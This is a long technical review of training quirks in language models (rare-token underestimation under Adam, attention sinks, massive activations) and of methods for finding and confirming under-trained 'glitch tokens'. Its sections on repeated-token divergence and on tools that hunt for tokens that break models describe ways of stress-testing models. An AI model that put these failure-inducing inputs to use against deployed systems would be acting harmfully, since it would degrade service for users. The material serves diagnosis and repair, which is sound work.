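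But computers round their numbers. The 16-bit format common in training can represent values about 0.008 apart near 1, but only 0.5 apart near 100, so shifting all the logits by the same large amount can erase small differences between them. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained small models at deliberately high learning rates, on about 28 times as much text as the standard rule recommends for their size. Runs with the lowest precision in the output layer broke down first, runs in the usual mixed format broke down later, and runs with a 32-bit output layer remained stable. Using SGD with momentum for the output layer also prevented the breakdown, without extra precision. It is not yet clear how far these results apply to larger models at normal learning rates.

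### Why rare tokens come out too improbable

Adam has another effect that doesn't cancel out. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, isolates it in a token's output bias, a single trainable number that some models add to the token's logit. If the token appears exactly once every N = 100 steps, its bias receives one large push up and 99 small pushes down. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency.

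Kar's exact solution is for RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average m. Right after the token appears, v is at its largest, so RMSProp divides the push up by a large number. During the long gap v fades, and RMSProp divides the pushes down by smaller and smaller numbers. With β₂ = 0.95 and a predicted probability that is exactly right, Kar's equations give a push up of about 4.5η, while the 99 pushes down add up to about 19.7η. The probability therefore falls. The pushes down get weaker as it falls, until the two sides balance at a probability that is too low. When N is large, the balance point is approximately

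predicted probability / true frequency = κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = N(1 − β₂)

Here κ = 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the ratio is 5 / (2 × 11.18), or about 22%. The table shows how the ratio depends on the gap and on β₂.

| Steps between occurrences | Ratio at β₂ = 0.95 | Ratio at β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 99.5% |
| 40 | 58% | 99% |
| 100 | 22% | 97.5% |
| 200 | 3% | 95% |

Lowering the learning rate doesn't remove the bias, because it scales the pushes in both directions equally. Real tokens also arrive irregularly, which makes the bias worse. In one of Kar's simulations with random arrivals, tokens ended up at about 3% of their true frequency, compared with the 22% given by the formula.

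Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data with known probabilities, in which half the model's vocabulary never occurred. The results below show that the common shift and the underestimation are separate effects. AMSGrad is a variant of Adam that keeps the largest v so far instead of letting it decay.

| Training algorithm | Average logit | Rare tokens: predicted / actual frequency |
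|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.00 | 80% |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −46.83 | 7% |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −8.45 | 94% |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | −5.25 | 87% |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.00 | 84% |

SGD has no bias in theory, so its 80% reflects unfinished training, and the test can't detect a bias smaller than that. AMSGrad shifts the average logit but does not noticeably underestimate rare tokens. Subtracting the average embedding after each step is a known remedy for the common shift, but it would not fix the underestimation. Coupled Adam avoids both the shift and the underestimation.

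The effect may be small in the first, large-scale round of training, because it depends on how many steps pass between a token's occurrences, and each step can cover millions of tokens. With 4 million tokens per step and β₂ = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. The rarest tokens in *TIDE*'s frequency figures occur about once in 120 million tokens, and for these the formula gives two-thirds of the true frequency. Later training on smaller batches could affect far more of the vocabulary. Kar's experiments were all small and synthetic, and nobody has shown that the bias noticeably changes how a large model writes rare words.

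### Massive activations and attention sinks

Training also leaves peculiarities in the layers between the input and output embeddings, where they can affect common tokens as well as rare ones. In each layer's attention step, every position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. The weights come from a softmax, so they must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In a widely discussed explanation, described in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, the spare weight collects on tokens that carry little information. These tokens, called attention sinks, are usually the first token or a punctuation mark.

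The same tokens often have massive activations, which are a few entries in the hidden state that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these through several models. One or two early layers add the huge values, the middle layers carry them, and late layers cancel them. In every model tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed in the first position. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their starting values. So an under-trained token can fail to trigger a mechanism that nearly every other token triggers, though the study did not test whether this affects the model's answers.

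They also trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are among the model's attention heads, the units that compute the weighted averages.

| Recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learning rate 0.0003, β₂ = 0.95 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
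| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Adjustable gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0003 increased the sink ratio from 18.6% to 46.0%, but it also made the model much better at predicting text. At 0.0012, the sink ratio fell again and perplexity was slightly worse. Sun and colleagues therefore read the ratio mainly as a sign of how well training went. Raising β₂ to 0.999 nearly removed the underestimation of rare tokens in Kar's small model, but it made Sun and colleagues' model worse overall.

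### Is the optimiser or the architecture to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations come from the optimiser (the training algorithm) or from the architecture (the model's design). *S2D* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that provide some of the evidence against the optimiser Adam. Models trained with Adam developed extreme outliers, while models trained with SGD had much milder ones. The outliers also disappeared, without reducing performance, when researchers rotated the coordinate axes along which Adam scales its updates.

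In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), three runs of the same Pythia model with different random seeds shared none of their three largest entries, so the model's design doesn't determine which entries become massive. In a small model, the peak fell as the weight decay λ increased, roughly in proportion to 1/√λ. The raw gradients in Pythia were far too weak to maintain the large values against weight decay, but they were strong enough after Adam divided them by √v.

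However, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations first appear in one layer, and attributed them to that layer's normalisation and feed-forward weights. This is only weak evidence against the optimiser being the cause, because the optimiser produced those weights. The table above gives better evidence. With the optimiser unchanged, an extra normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and hardly affected the sinks.

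Attention sinks and massive activations may also need separate explanations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that attributes sinks to softmax and massive activations partly to optimisers like Adam. Consistent with this, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that a modified softmax, whose weights can sum to less than 1, removes the sink but leaves the massive activations.

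If changing either the optimiser or the normalisation can prevent massive activations, then producing them requires both the usual optimiser and the usual normalisation, so the two explanations seem partly compatible. The evidence that the architecture is responsible is stronger for sinks, since the gates nearly eliminated them without any change of optimiser.

### How a repeated token can pass for the first one

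Asking a language model to repeat one word many times can make it break off and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks. To create a sink at the first token, a model has to recognise which token is first. In LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, the first attention layer does this indirectly, through heads that mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself, which gives it a distinctive hidden state. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that state by adding very large values, which attract attention in later layers.

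A long run of one token produces nearly the same state. Suppose k ordinary tokens precede n copies of a word, and a head spreads its attention evenly. The ordinary tokens receive a share of

k / (k + n)

With 20 ordinary tokens and 1,000 copies of a repeated token, the ordinary tokens get about 2% of the attention. The other 98% goes to the copies, which are identical, so their average is the same as any one of them. The layer's output is therefore almost what it would compute for the repeated token alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of a single copy with nothing before it.

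The neurons then respond to each copy as if it were a first token, and the copies attract more attention than they normally would. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Switching off the neurons reduced the abnormally large values in both the first token and the copies, which is good evidence that the same neurons cause both. A patch that held a neuron at its ordinary value everywhere after the first position stopped the failure in the researchers' examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points.

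Some of the explanation is specific to LLaMA-2, whose first layer behaved differently from those of the other models. Even in LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks, and Yona and colleagues could not identify why. A tester who chose one of those words could miss the fault, and one who stopped at 100 repetitions would probably miss it in all four models.

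## Finding suspect tokens in the tokeniser and the weights

Someone with a model's files can find most of its badly under-trained tokens without seeing the training data. The tokeniser shows which tokens ordinary text can produce, and the embeddings partly reflect how often each token occurred in training. Together they reduce a vocabulary of 50,000 or 250,000 entries to a list short enough to test with prompts. That testing is still needed because neither source proves that a token will cause problems.

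### Decoding and re-encoding every token

The procedure starts by converting every token in the vocabulary to text and back to find unreachable tokens. The token "zabu" from the toy corpus passes this test. A token such as "123" fails if the developers have set the tokeniser to split numbers into single digits.

The check also catches configuration errors. Stability AI built StableLM2's tokeniser from an OpenAI vocabulary and added digit splitting, which should have made the old multi-digit tokens unreachable. Land and Bartolo found that these tokens were still reachable because of a faulty configuration. They found the opposite error in Google's Gemma, where the tokeniser was splitting up HTML tags that had their own tokens. Google fixed this after their report.

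Tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes have no readable text, so the round trip fails. Land and Bartolo exclude these partial tokens and unreachable tokens because a script can't easily build a test prompt around either kind. They list special tokens separately, which they recognise by patterns such as angle brackets. Partial tokens can still cause failures, as the improbable bigrams showed, so they need a separate test.

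A tokeniser produces some tokens only in certain contexts. The GPT-4 vocabulary includes "$PostalCodesNL", but a space before the dollar sign makes the tokeniser split the string differently, so a tester who pastes it after a space may be testing other tokens. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, therefore re-tokenised each suspect string alone and in eight short contexts, such as between the letters "x" and "y". Of the 291 open model repositories they examined, 92 had input embeddings of almost zero length, but only 67 had such embeddings for tokens that input text could produce.

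### Separate embeddings: measure the length

The next step is to rank the remaining tokens. If a model has separate ("untied") input and output embeddings, Land and Bartolo use the norm, or length, of the input embedding. For an embedding e = (a, b, c, …) this is

‖e‖ = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

The shortest embeddings are the most suspect, because weight decay shrinks the input embedding of a token that never occurs. Suppose an unused token's embedding starts at (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With the example settings from the previous section, it ends at about (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05.

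Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training four small models on data in which 500 tokens never occurred. The models had either shared or separate input and output embeddings, with or without weight decay on them. The unused tokens' input embeddings shrank only in the model with separate embeddings and weight decay, to about 41% of their starting length, as the formula predicts.

Embeddings can shrink much further in large models. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 251 input embeddings with lengths below one millionth, and none of their tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data. The embeddings of all the tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample was only about 0.007% of the training text, so a token's absence from it is weak evidence by itself that the token never occurred in training. But 250 of the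 251 lengths fall between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, which is roughly what the published training schedule would produce for a token that never occurred. Even one occurrence would probably have moved an embedding out of that range.

Many of the affected tokens are ordinary text, including pieces of Telugu and Basque words in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Fine-tuned versions of a model inherit its near-zero embeddings, so a tester should expect to find the same suspect tokens in them.

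### Shared embeddings: measure the direction

Liu and colleagues found reachable near-zero embeddings in 67 of 190 models with separate embeddings and in none of 101 with shared ("tied") ones. With shared embeddings, unused tokens drift together instead of shrinking. Land and Bartolo therefore choose n tokens that they know to be unused, average their embeddings to get a reference u, and calculate every token's cosine distance from it:

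u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if e and u point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose two unused tokens have the embeddings (2, 4) and (4, 4), so that u = (3, 4).

| Token | Embedding | Length | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zabu" | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.00 |
| "rul" | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.04 |
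| "king" | (4, −3) | 5 | 1.00 |

Length can't separate "rul" from "king", and it makes "zabu" look like the best-trained token. Cosine distance ranks both unused tokens ahead of "king".

GPT-2 has shared embeddings. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) looked up 97 of its tokens that had failed Land and Bartolo's prompts and found 50 of them among the shortest tenth of embeddings, about five times the number expected by chance. Searching only that tenth would still have missed nearly half of the 97.

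Good reference tokens include spare special tokens, byte values that never occur in valid text, and embedding rows beyond the end of the vocabulary. A marker such as "<mask>" is riskier because it may have occurred in the training text. Developers can avoid this risk by reserving tokens before training. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reserves three tokens in each model and keeps them out of the training data, and *MUTANT* (2025) does the same with a small set of dummy tokens. Training must change the reserved tokens' output embeddings, although *From Where Words Come* describes the reserved embeddings as unchanged. The method still works as long as they change in the same way as those of other unused tokens.

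The exact formula seems to matter less. In Gemma, all the embeddings point in similar directions, so Land and Bartolo also tried subtracting the average embedding first and, separately, removing the direction of greatest variation. For Gemma 2B, the plain distance led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, subtracting the average led to 3,310, and removing the direction of greatest variation led to 2,889. Neither alternative was consistently better across models.

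### How good is the ranking?

The best test of these indicators is on OLMo v1.7, whose training counts are known. All the indicators tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude.

Land and Bartolo then ran their test prompts on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 most suspect tokens (2%) would have found 175 of the 191, or 92%. (Their survey table gives 178 for this model, and they do not explain the difference.) About 18% of the 993 failed the prompts, compared with 0.03% of the rest.

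Most of the 993 candidates passed, so a high rank is only a reason to test a token. The 92% depends on which responses to the prompts count as failures. Few other models have public training counts for the same comparison.

The 2% cut-off is not right for every model. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested (83%) failed, so there are very probably many more just past the cut-off. A tester should keep going down the ranking until failures become rare. A histogram can help, since most of the models in the survey have a separate peak of tokens near zero.

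### When the weights mislead

The length of an input embedding depends on choices that developers often don't document. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so a tester has to use its output embeddings instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, unused embeddings kept their starting values, but those values were small, so length still identifies suspect tokens fairly well.

Newer models provide other exceptions. Quemy reports that all the embeddings in Gemma 4 have the same length by design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has separate embeddings, so its tokens would usually be ranked by length, but its shortest embeddings belong to frequent tokens (the rank correlation between length and frequency is −0.29). The frequencies come from Wikipedia articles that contain only 44% of the vocabulary, so they provide little evidence about the rarest tokens, but they are reason enough not to trust length alone for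 this model.

Some suspect tokens in gpt-oss have long embeddings. A search that started with the shortest embeddings would have reached the Chinese spam phrases in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* last, including those that GPT-5 could not translate.

The clearest reversal concerns the centroid, the average of all the embeddings in a vocabulary. After discovering the anomalous tokens by chance, Rumbelow and Watkins hypothesised that these were the tokens nearest the centroid. They checked this in three models that share the GPT-2 tokeniser. The last column gives the distance from the centroid to one anomalous token in each model.

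| Model | Nearest token | Average token | Farthest token | Anomalous example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.53 | 3.39 | 5.57 | " TheNitrome": 1.54 |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.31 | " SolidGoldMagikarp": 0.06 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.10 | 1.84 | 3.34 | " TheNitrome": 3.32 |

The hypothesis that anomalous tokens lie near the centroid held for GPT-2 small and GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the anomalous tokens were among the farthest from the centroid, and the nearest were common words such as " It" and " That". A tester who flagged the tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2 XL would have picked out some of its best-trained tokens.

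Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the embeddings of anomalous tokens stay close to their starting values, and that those values differed between models. This is plausible for GPT-J, which has separate input and output embeddings. In the two GPT-2 models, training also moves the embeddings of unused tokens, so starting values can't be the full explanation. Nobody seems to have established why these two models differ.

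Comparing suspect tokens with known unused ones would have worked in all three models. Control characters, which appear untrained in GPT-2, are near the centroid in GPT-2 small and far from it in GPT-2 XL. In both models, the anomalous token " TheNitrome" is at almost the same distance from the centroid as the control characters.

### Searching by neighbourhood

If under-trained tokens lie close together, finding one should help to find others. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents GlitchHunter, a tool built on this idea. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, then divides the tokens into clusters using the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly connected groups in a network. It prompts the model to repeat about 5% of the tokens in each cluster, and discards any cluster in which the model repeats every sampled token correctly.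 It then rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until there are no more clusters to discard.

Across eight open models, 99.4% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens, but it found only 63.2% of those that a full sweep found. It used roughly a quarter of the time and text of the full sweep. It may miss some glitch tokens because it tests only a sample from each cluster. If a cluster of 40 tokens contains four glitch tokens and the tool tests two of the 40 at random, there is an 81% chance that both pass and the search drops all four glitch tokens.

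These figures aren't comparable with the 92% for OLMo, because Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Their results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. Many of the 2,300 are probably well-trained tokens that the model can't spell or count.

Li and colleagues also tried the centroid idea as a baseline, grouping tokens into 50 clusters and reporting the cluster nearest the centre. This found 24% of the glitch tokens on average, and most of the tokens it reported were not glitch tokens. Oddly, it found 41% in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. The broader definition of a glitch token may explain these results, since tokens that fail only at spelling needn't lie near the unused ones.

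Nearest neighbours can also be misleading, because you can infer almost nothing about a word from finding a glitch token next to it. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that in all three models the anomalous tokens seemed closer to everything than anything else was. Quemy explains how short embeddings produce this effect. Two embeddings of length 1 that point in unrelated directions are about √2, or 1.41, apart. An embedding close to zero is only about 1 away from either of them, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of thousands of unrelated tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99.7% of the other tokens have their nearest neighbour among the shortest tenth of the embeddings.

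### Reading the output matrix

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a method that uses only the output embeddings and runs no prompts. Stacked as rows, these embeddings form a matrix W, and singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, rewrites it as

W = U S Vᵀ

This gives a set of directions, ordered by how much of the matrix they account for. S holds the strength of each direction, and U records how far each token lies along it. A token's score is

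score = S₁|U₁| + S₂|U₂| + S₃|U₃| + …

with the U values taken from that token's row. Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average become candidates.

In gpt-oss-120b, this flags 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary. Reserved entries score lowest, followed by a dense group of Chinese gambling phrases. Phrases of this kind also had unusually long input embeddings, which is a good reason to check both the input and output sides of a model. In Gemma 2 2B, the lowest scorers are mostly single characters and control characters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they include the Thai words for "that" and "have", which are unlikely to be rare in Thai. A round-trip check would show whether Thai text ever produces those tokens.

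Nobody has yet measured how many glitch tokens the method finds or how many of its candidates are false alarms. The algebra suggests that the score largely measures the length of a token's output embedding, because the products S₁U₁, S₂U₂ and so on are that embedding in rotated coordinates, and rotation doesn't change length. For example, an embedding with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5 and scores 7, while one with coordinates (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and scores 0.7. The score could therefore miss an unused token whose output embedding has normal length but points in the direction typical of unused tokens. Liu and colleagues found that 92% of a sample of tokens with near-zero input embeddings had output embeddings at least 30% as long as the median.

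The same decomposition can also help find material that is over-represented in a model's training data. Miyashita lists the 20 tokens that lie farthest along each of the strongest directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, both before and after post-training, some lists contained vocabulary he judged unfit to print. He takes this as a sign that the training data contained too much of this material, since rare material should not produce a strong direction.

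That inference may not always hold. In Gemma 2 2B, the most coherent list consists of words spelled with the long s (ſ) of old printed books. Their average cosine similarity is 0.88, and Miyashita concludes that the training data contained many such books. But Land and Bartolo found that many tokens with this letter, such as "müſſen", were under-trained in the first generation of Gemma. Unused tokens drift in a common direction, so a large group of them could produce the same strong direction and high similarity. Asking the model to repeat the listed words would help show whether it saw them often in training or hardly at all.

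### What is lost when the weights are closed

Without the weights, a tester can't calculate any of these indicators. The tester can still show by prompting that a particular token fails, but has no ranking for deciding which tokens to try first or when to stop.

A closed model's tokeniser may still be public. OpenAI publishes its own, and the gpt-oss tokeniser extends the one for GPT-4o, so testers can use the open gpt-oss weights to find candidate tokens for closed models with nearly the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a similar way, using tokens such as " ForCanBeConverted" that had failed in open models with a related tokeniser. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. Lists taken from another model are incomplete, however, because models that share a tokeniser can differ greatly in which tokens they failed to learn.

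A tester who has the tokeniser but no related open model can still find some suspect tokens. For Anthropic's Claude 2, Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since these are likely to be leftover merge fragments. They found candidates such as "TrileptonPatTuple", which is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of the candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to do so in Claude 3, for which Anthropic's published tokeniser was no longer accurate. If the tokeniser is secret too, a tester can't tell whether a suspicious string reaches the model as one token or as several familiar ones.

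## Confirming glitch tokens by prompting the model

A token's embedding can suggest that it is a glitch token, but testers have to prompt the model to confirm it. They usually ask the model to repeat the token, and often also to spell it or count its characters. The results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on what counts as a failure. For Llama 2 7B, published tests have reported from 20 to 6,425 glitch tokens.

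### Repetition, spelling and counting

Li and colleagues gave each model three tasks for every token in its vocabulary: repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and state its length. For "Hello", the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. Each prompt starts with three worked examples, for an English word, a number and a string of punctuation marks. It ends with the opening words of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string", which makes a refusal or a change of subject less likely. (In the published repetition prompt, the third example miscopies its string by dropping a dollar sign, though this may only be a typesetting error.) Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, ran each experiment five times, and counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any task.

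Many of the responses counted as failures have an obvious cause other than a token the model never learned. GPT-3.5 repeated "romatic" as "romantic". Asked to spell "hierarchy" with hyphens, it answered "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", apparently mixing in the word "hyphens" from the request. GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer test, GlitchQuiz, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. Tang and colleagues later used it with very short prompts in their work on repairing glitch tokens.

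| Task | Prompt, followed by the token | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Repeat the string:" | the answer matches the token byte for byte |
| Spelling | "Spell character by character:" | the characters come in the right order |
| Counting | "Count the characters:" | the number in the answer is right |

The model always picks the most probable next token and stops after 64 tokens. This limit could cut off the spelling of very long tokens, since a model that writes a hyphen after each letter may reach it after 32 letters. Tang and colleagues also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models, which might otherwise have done better at spelling and counting.

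Testers also need to decide in advance how exact a copy has to be. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even when the token is normal. If a missing space counts as a failure, the test will wrongly flag some normal tokens.

### What to compare the failures with

A failure is evidence about the token only if the model can do the same task on other strings. Testing ordinary words checks whether the prompt causes the failure, and testing nonsense strings checks whether strange text does, as in the 2023 comparison of older models. Splitting the same string into different tokens, as with the improbable bigrams, is a better control still. For spelling and counting, the control strings should also be the same length as the tokens, since longer strings are probably harder however the tokeniser splits them.

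Controls also show how often a test fails for reasons unrelated to the token. This matters a great deal when a tester sweeps a whole vocabulary. Suppose that a model fails each of three tests on 5% of perfectly good tokens, and that these failures are independent. A rule that flags a token after any one failure will then flag

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

of the good tokens, or about 18,000 in a vocabulary of 128,256. A rule that requires all three failures will flag 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is about 16 tokens. Real failures tend to occur together, so the difference will be smaller in practice, but it can still be very large.

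### The 1% criterion

Land and Bartolo wrote three prompts that make it as easy as possible for the model to produce the token. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, shows 19 trials with the token, and leaves the next output blank. The second shows an assistant quoting a nonsense word and saying it has no known meaning, followed by a question about what the token means, so the answer should start by quoting the token. The third consists of the token written nine times in a row. All three work on models without post-training.

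The model generates three tokens after each prompt. At each of these nine positions, the test records the probability of the token in question, and it keeps the highest value:

score = highest p(token) over 3 prompts × 3 positions

Land and Bartolo confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 0.01 when prompted to repeat it. This is much stricter than requiring only that the model fail to repeat the token. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4. At temperature 0 it will write the wrong token and fail a repetition test, but 0.3 is 30 times the threshold, so the token would not be confirmed as under-trained.

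The criterion typically confirms between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as glitch tokens, though the share ranges from about 0.01% in Jamba to 1.6% in Qwen1.5 32B. No model's share could have exceeded 2%, because Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspect 2% of tokens.

A low score doesn't always mean a token is under-trained. Jamba's embeddings show that its start-of-text marker occurred in training, but the marker's score was only about one in a hundred million. Presumably, the marker appeared only as an input, so the model never had to predict it. A model that strongly favors English may also translate a foreign word instead of copying it. But a token that scores above 1% can still cause errors in ordinary use, where prompts don't contain 19 examples of how to repeat it.

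### GlitchMiner: searching for uncertainty

A ranking by embeddings can miss tokens that are well trained but still fail. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search instead for tokens that leave the model uncertain what to write. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the answer up to the opening quotation mark, so the very next token should be the one under test. They measure the uncertainty of this prediction by its entropy:

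H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If there were only four possible tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.17. If it gave each of them 0.25, the entropy would be 1.39.

Computing the entropy for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, which is what the method tries to avoid. After removing special, undecodable and unreachable tokens, it proceeds as follows:

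1. Start with one token, the pivot c. By default this is the token with the shortest embedding, though random starting points worked about as well. Compute its entropy H(c) and the gradient g, which describes how the entropy would change if the pivot's embedding changed slightly.
2. Find the 32 untested tokens whose embeddings are closest to the pivot's.
3. Estimate the entropy of each one from the gradient, without running the model again: H(t) ≈ H(c) + g · (e(t) − e(c)).
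4. Test the eight tokens with the highest estimates.
5. Compute the actual entropy of those eight, make the highest one the new pivot, and repeat.

For example, suppose the pivot has an entropy of 2 and a gradient of (1, −2), and a neighbour's embedding differs from the pivot's by (0.2, −0.1). The estimate for the neighbour is 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.4. This first-order estimate treats entropy as changing linearly, which is accurate only over short distances, so the search stays among near neighbours. Wu and colleagues found that larger neighbourhoods generally produced fewer glitch tokens, and that the yield dropped sharply when they removed the restriction.

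To confirm a candidate, they use their own prompt and two others, adapted from Li and colleagues and from Land and Bartolo. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model's most probable next token is wrong on all three. The correct answer is the candidate token itself, so a model that would have written the same string in smaller tokens also fails.

Wu and colleagues then compared GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's method on ten models. The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found among its first 1,000 and 2,000 candidates for five of the models, and the average across all ten.

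| Model | Embeddings, 1,000 | GlitchMiner, 1,000 | Embeddings, 2,000 | GlitchMiner, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 554 | 612 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found more glitch tokens than a ranking by embeddings in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but its average advantage at 2,000 candidates was only about 11%. The advantage was by far the largest in Llama 2 and Mistral, where Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 20 and 53 under-trained tokens. The ranking probably runs out of under-trained tokens quickly in these models, while GlitchMiner keeps finding tokens that fail for other reasons. In Qwen2.5, nearly every candidate failed with either method, so the simpler ranking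 did just as well.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the older methods. Wu and colleagues say Land and Bartolo's method ranks tokens by embedding length, but Land and Bartolo use embedding direction for models with shared embeddings, such as Gemma. GlitchHunter, Li and colleagues' clustering tool, found an average of only 83 glitch tokens in 2,000 candidates. But it was built to narrow down clusters rather than to rank tokens, so a fixed number of candidates may not suit it.

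A search for high-entropy tokens could also miss confident mistakes. In 2023, ChatGPT reliably repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and a model that always gives the same wrong answer may well have low entropy. Glitch tokens had higher entropy than normal tokens on average in all ten models, but some individual glitch tokens could still have low entropy.

### GlitchProber: screening by internal activations

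*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. The tool first prompts the model to repeat each token in a random tenth of the vocabulary. It compresses the attention weights and other activations from selected layers into 75 numbers per token, and trains a classifier to separate the tokens that failed from those that passed. The classifier then screens the rest of the vocabulary, which is fast because each token needs only one pass through the model instead of a complete answer. Finally, the tool prompts the model to repeat each token that the classifier flagged.

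On average over five models, this method found 64% of the known glitch tokens and took 89 minutes, compared with nearly 27 hours for a full sweep. The full sweep ran several tasks per token, which exaggerates the time saved. None of the reported tokens was a false alarm, but the design guarantees this because the final check is the same test that defines a glitch token.

### Twenty glitch tokens or six thousand

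The four tests described so far give very different counts for Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The last three counts are for the chat version.

| Test | What counts as a glitch token | Tokens tested | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% criterion | probability below 1% on all three prompts | 639 | 20 |
| GlitchMiner | wrong first choice on all three prompts | 2,000 | 532 |
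| GlitchHunter's three tasks | failure on any task, after worked examples | 32,000 | about 2,300 |
| GlitchProber's repetition task | failure on one prompt, without worked examples | 32,000 | 6,425 |

One repetition prompt flagged almost three times as many tokens as a set of three tasks, which is surprising because failing any one of the three was enough to flag a token. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues gave the model worked examples and the beginning of the answer, while Zhang and colleagues only asked, "Can you repeat the token", followed by the token and a request to return it. The wording of the prompt may therefore matter more than the number of tasks.

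Most of the tokens flagged by the broader tests are probably not under-trained. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the text in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, averaged over seven models. Tokens that hardly ever occurred in training are very unlikely to make up that much of ordinary text, so many of the flagged tokens must be common ones that the model handles badly in these particular tasks. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 also share a tokeniser and training data, but they had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of 34%. If most failures came from a lack of training examples, the overlap should be much greater.

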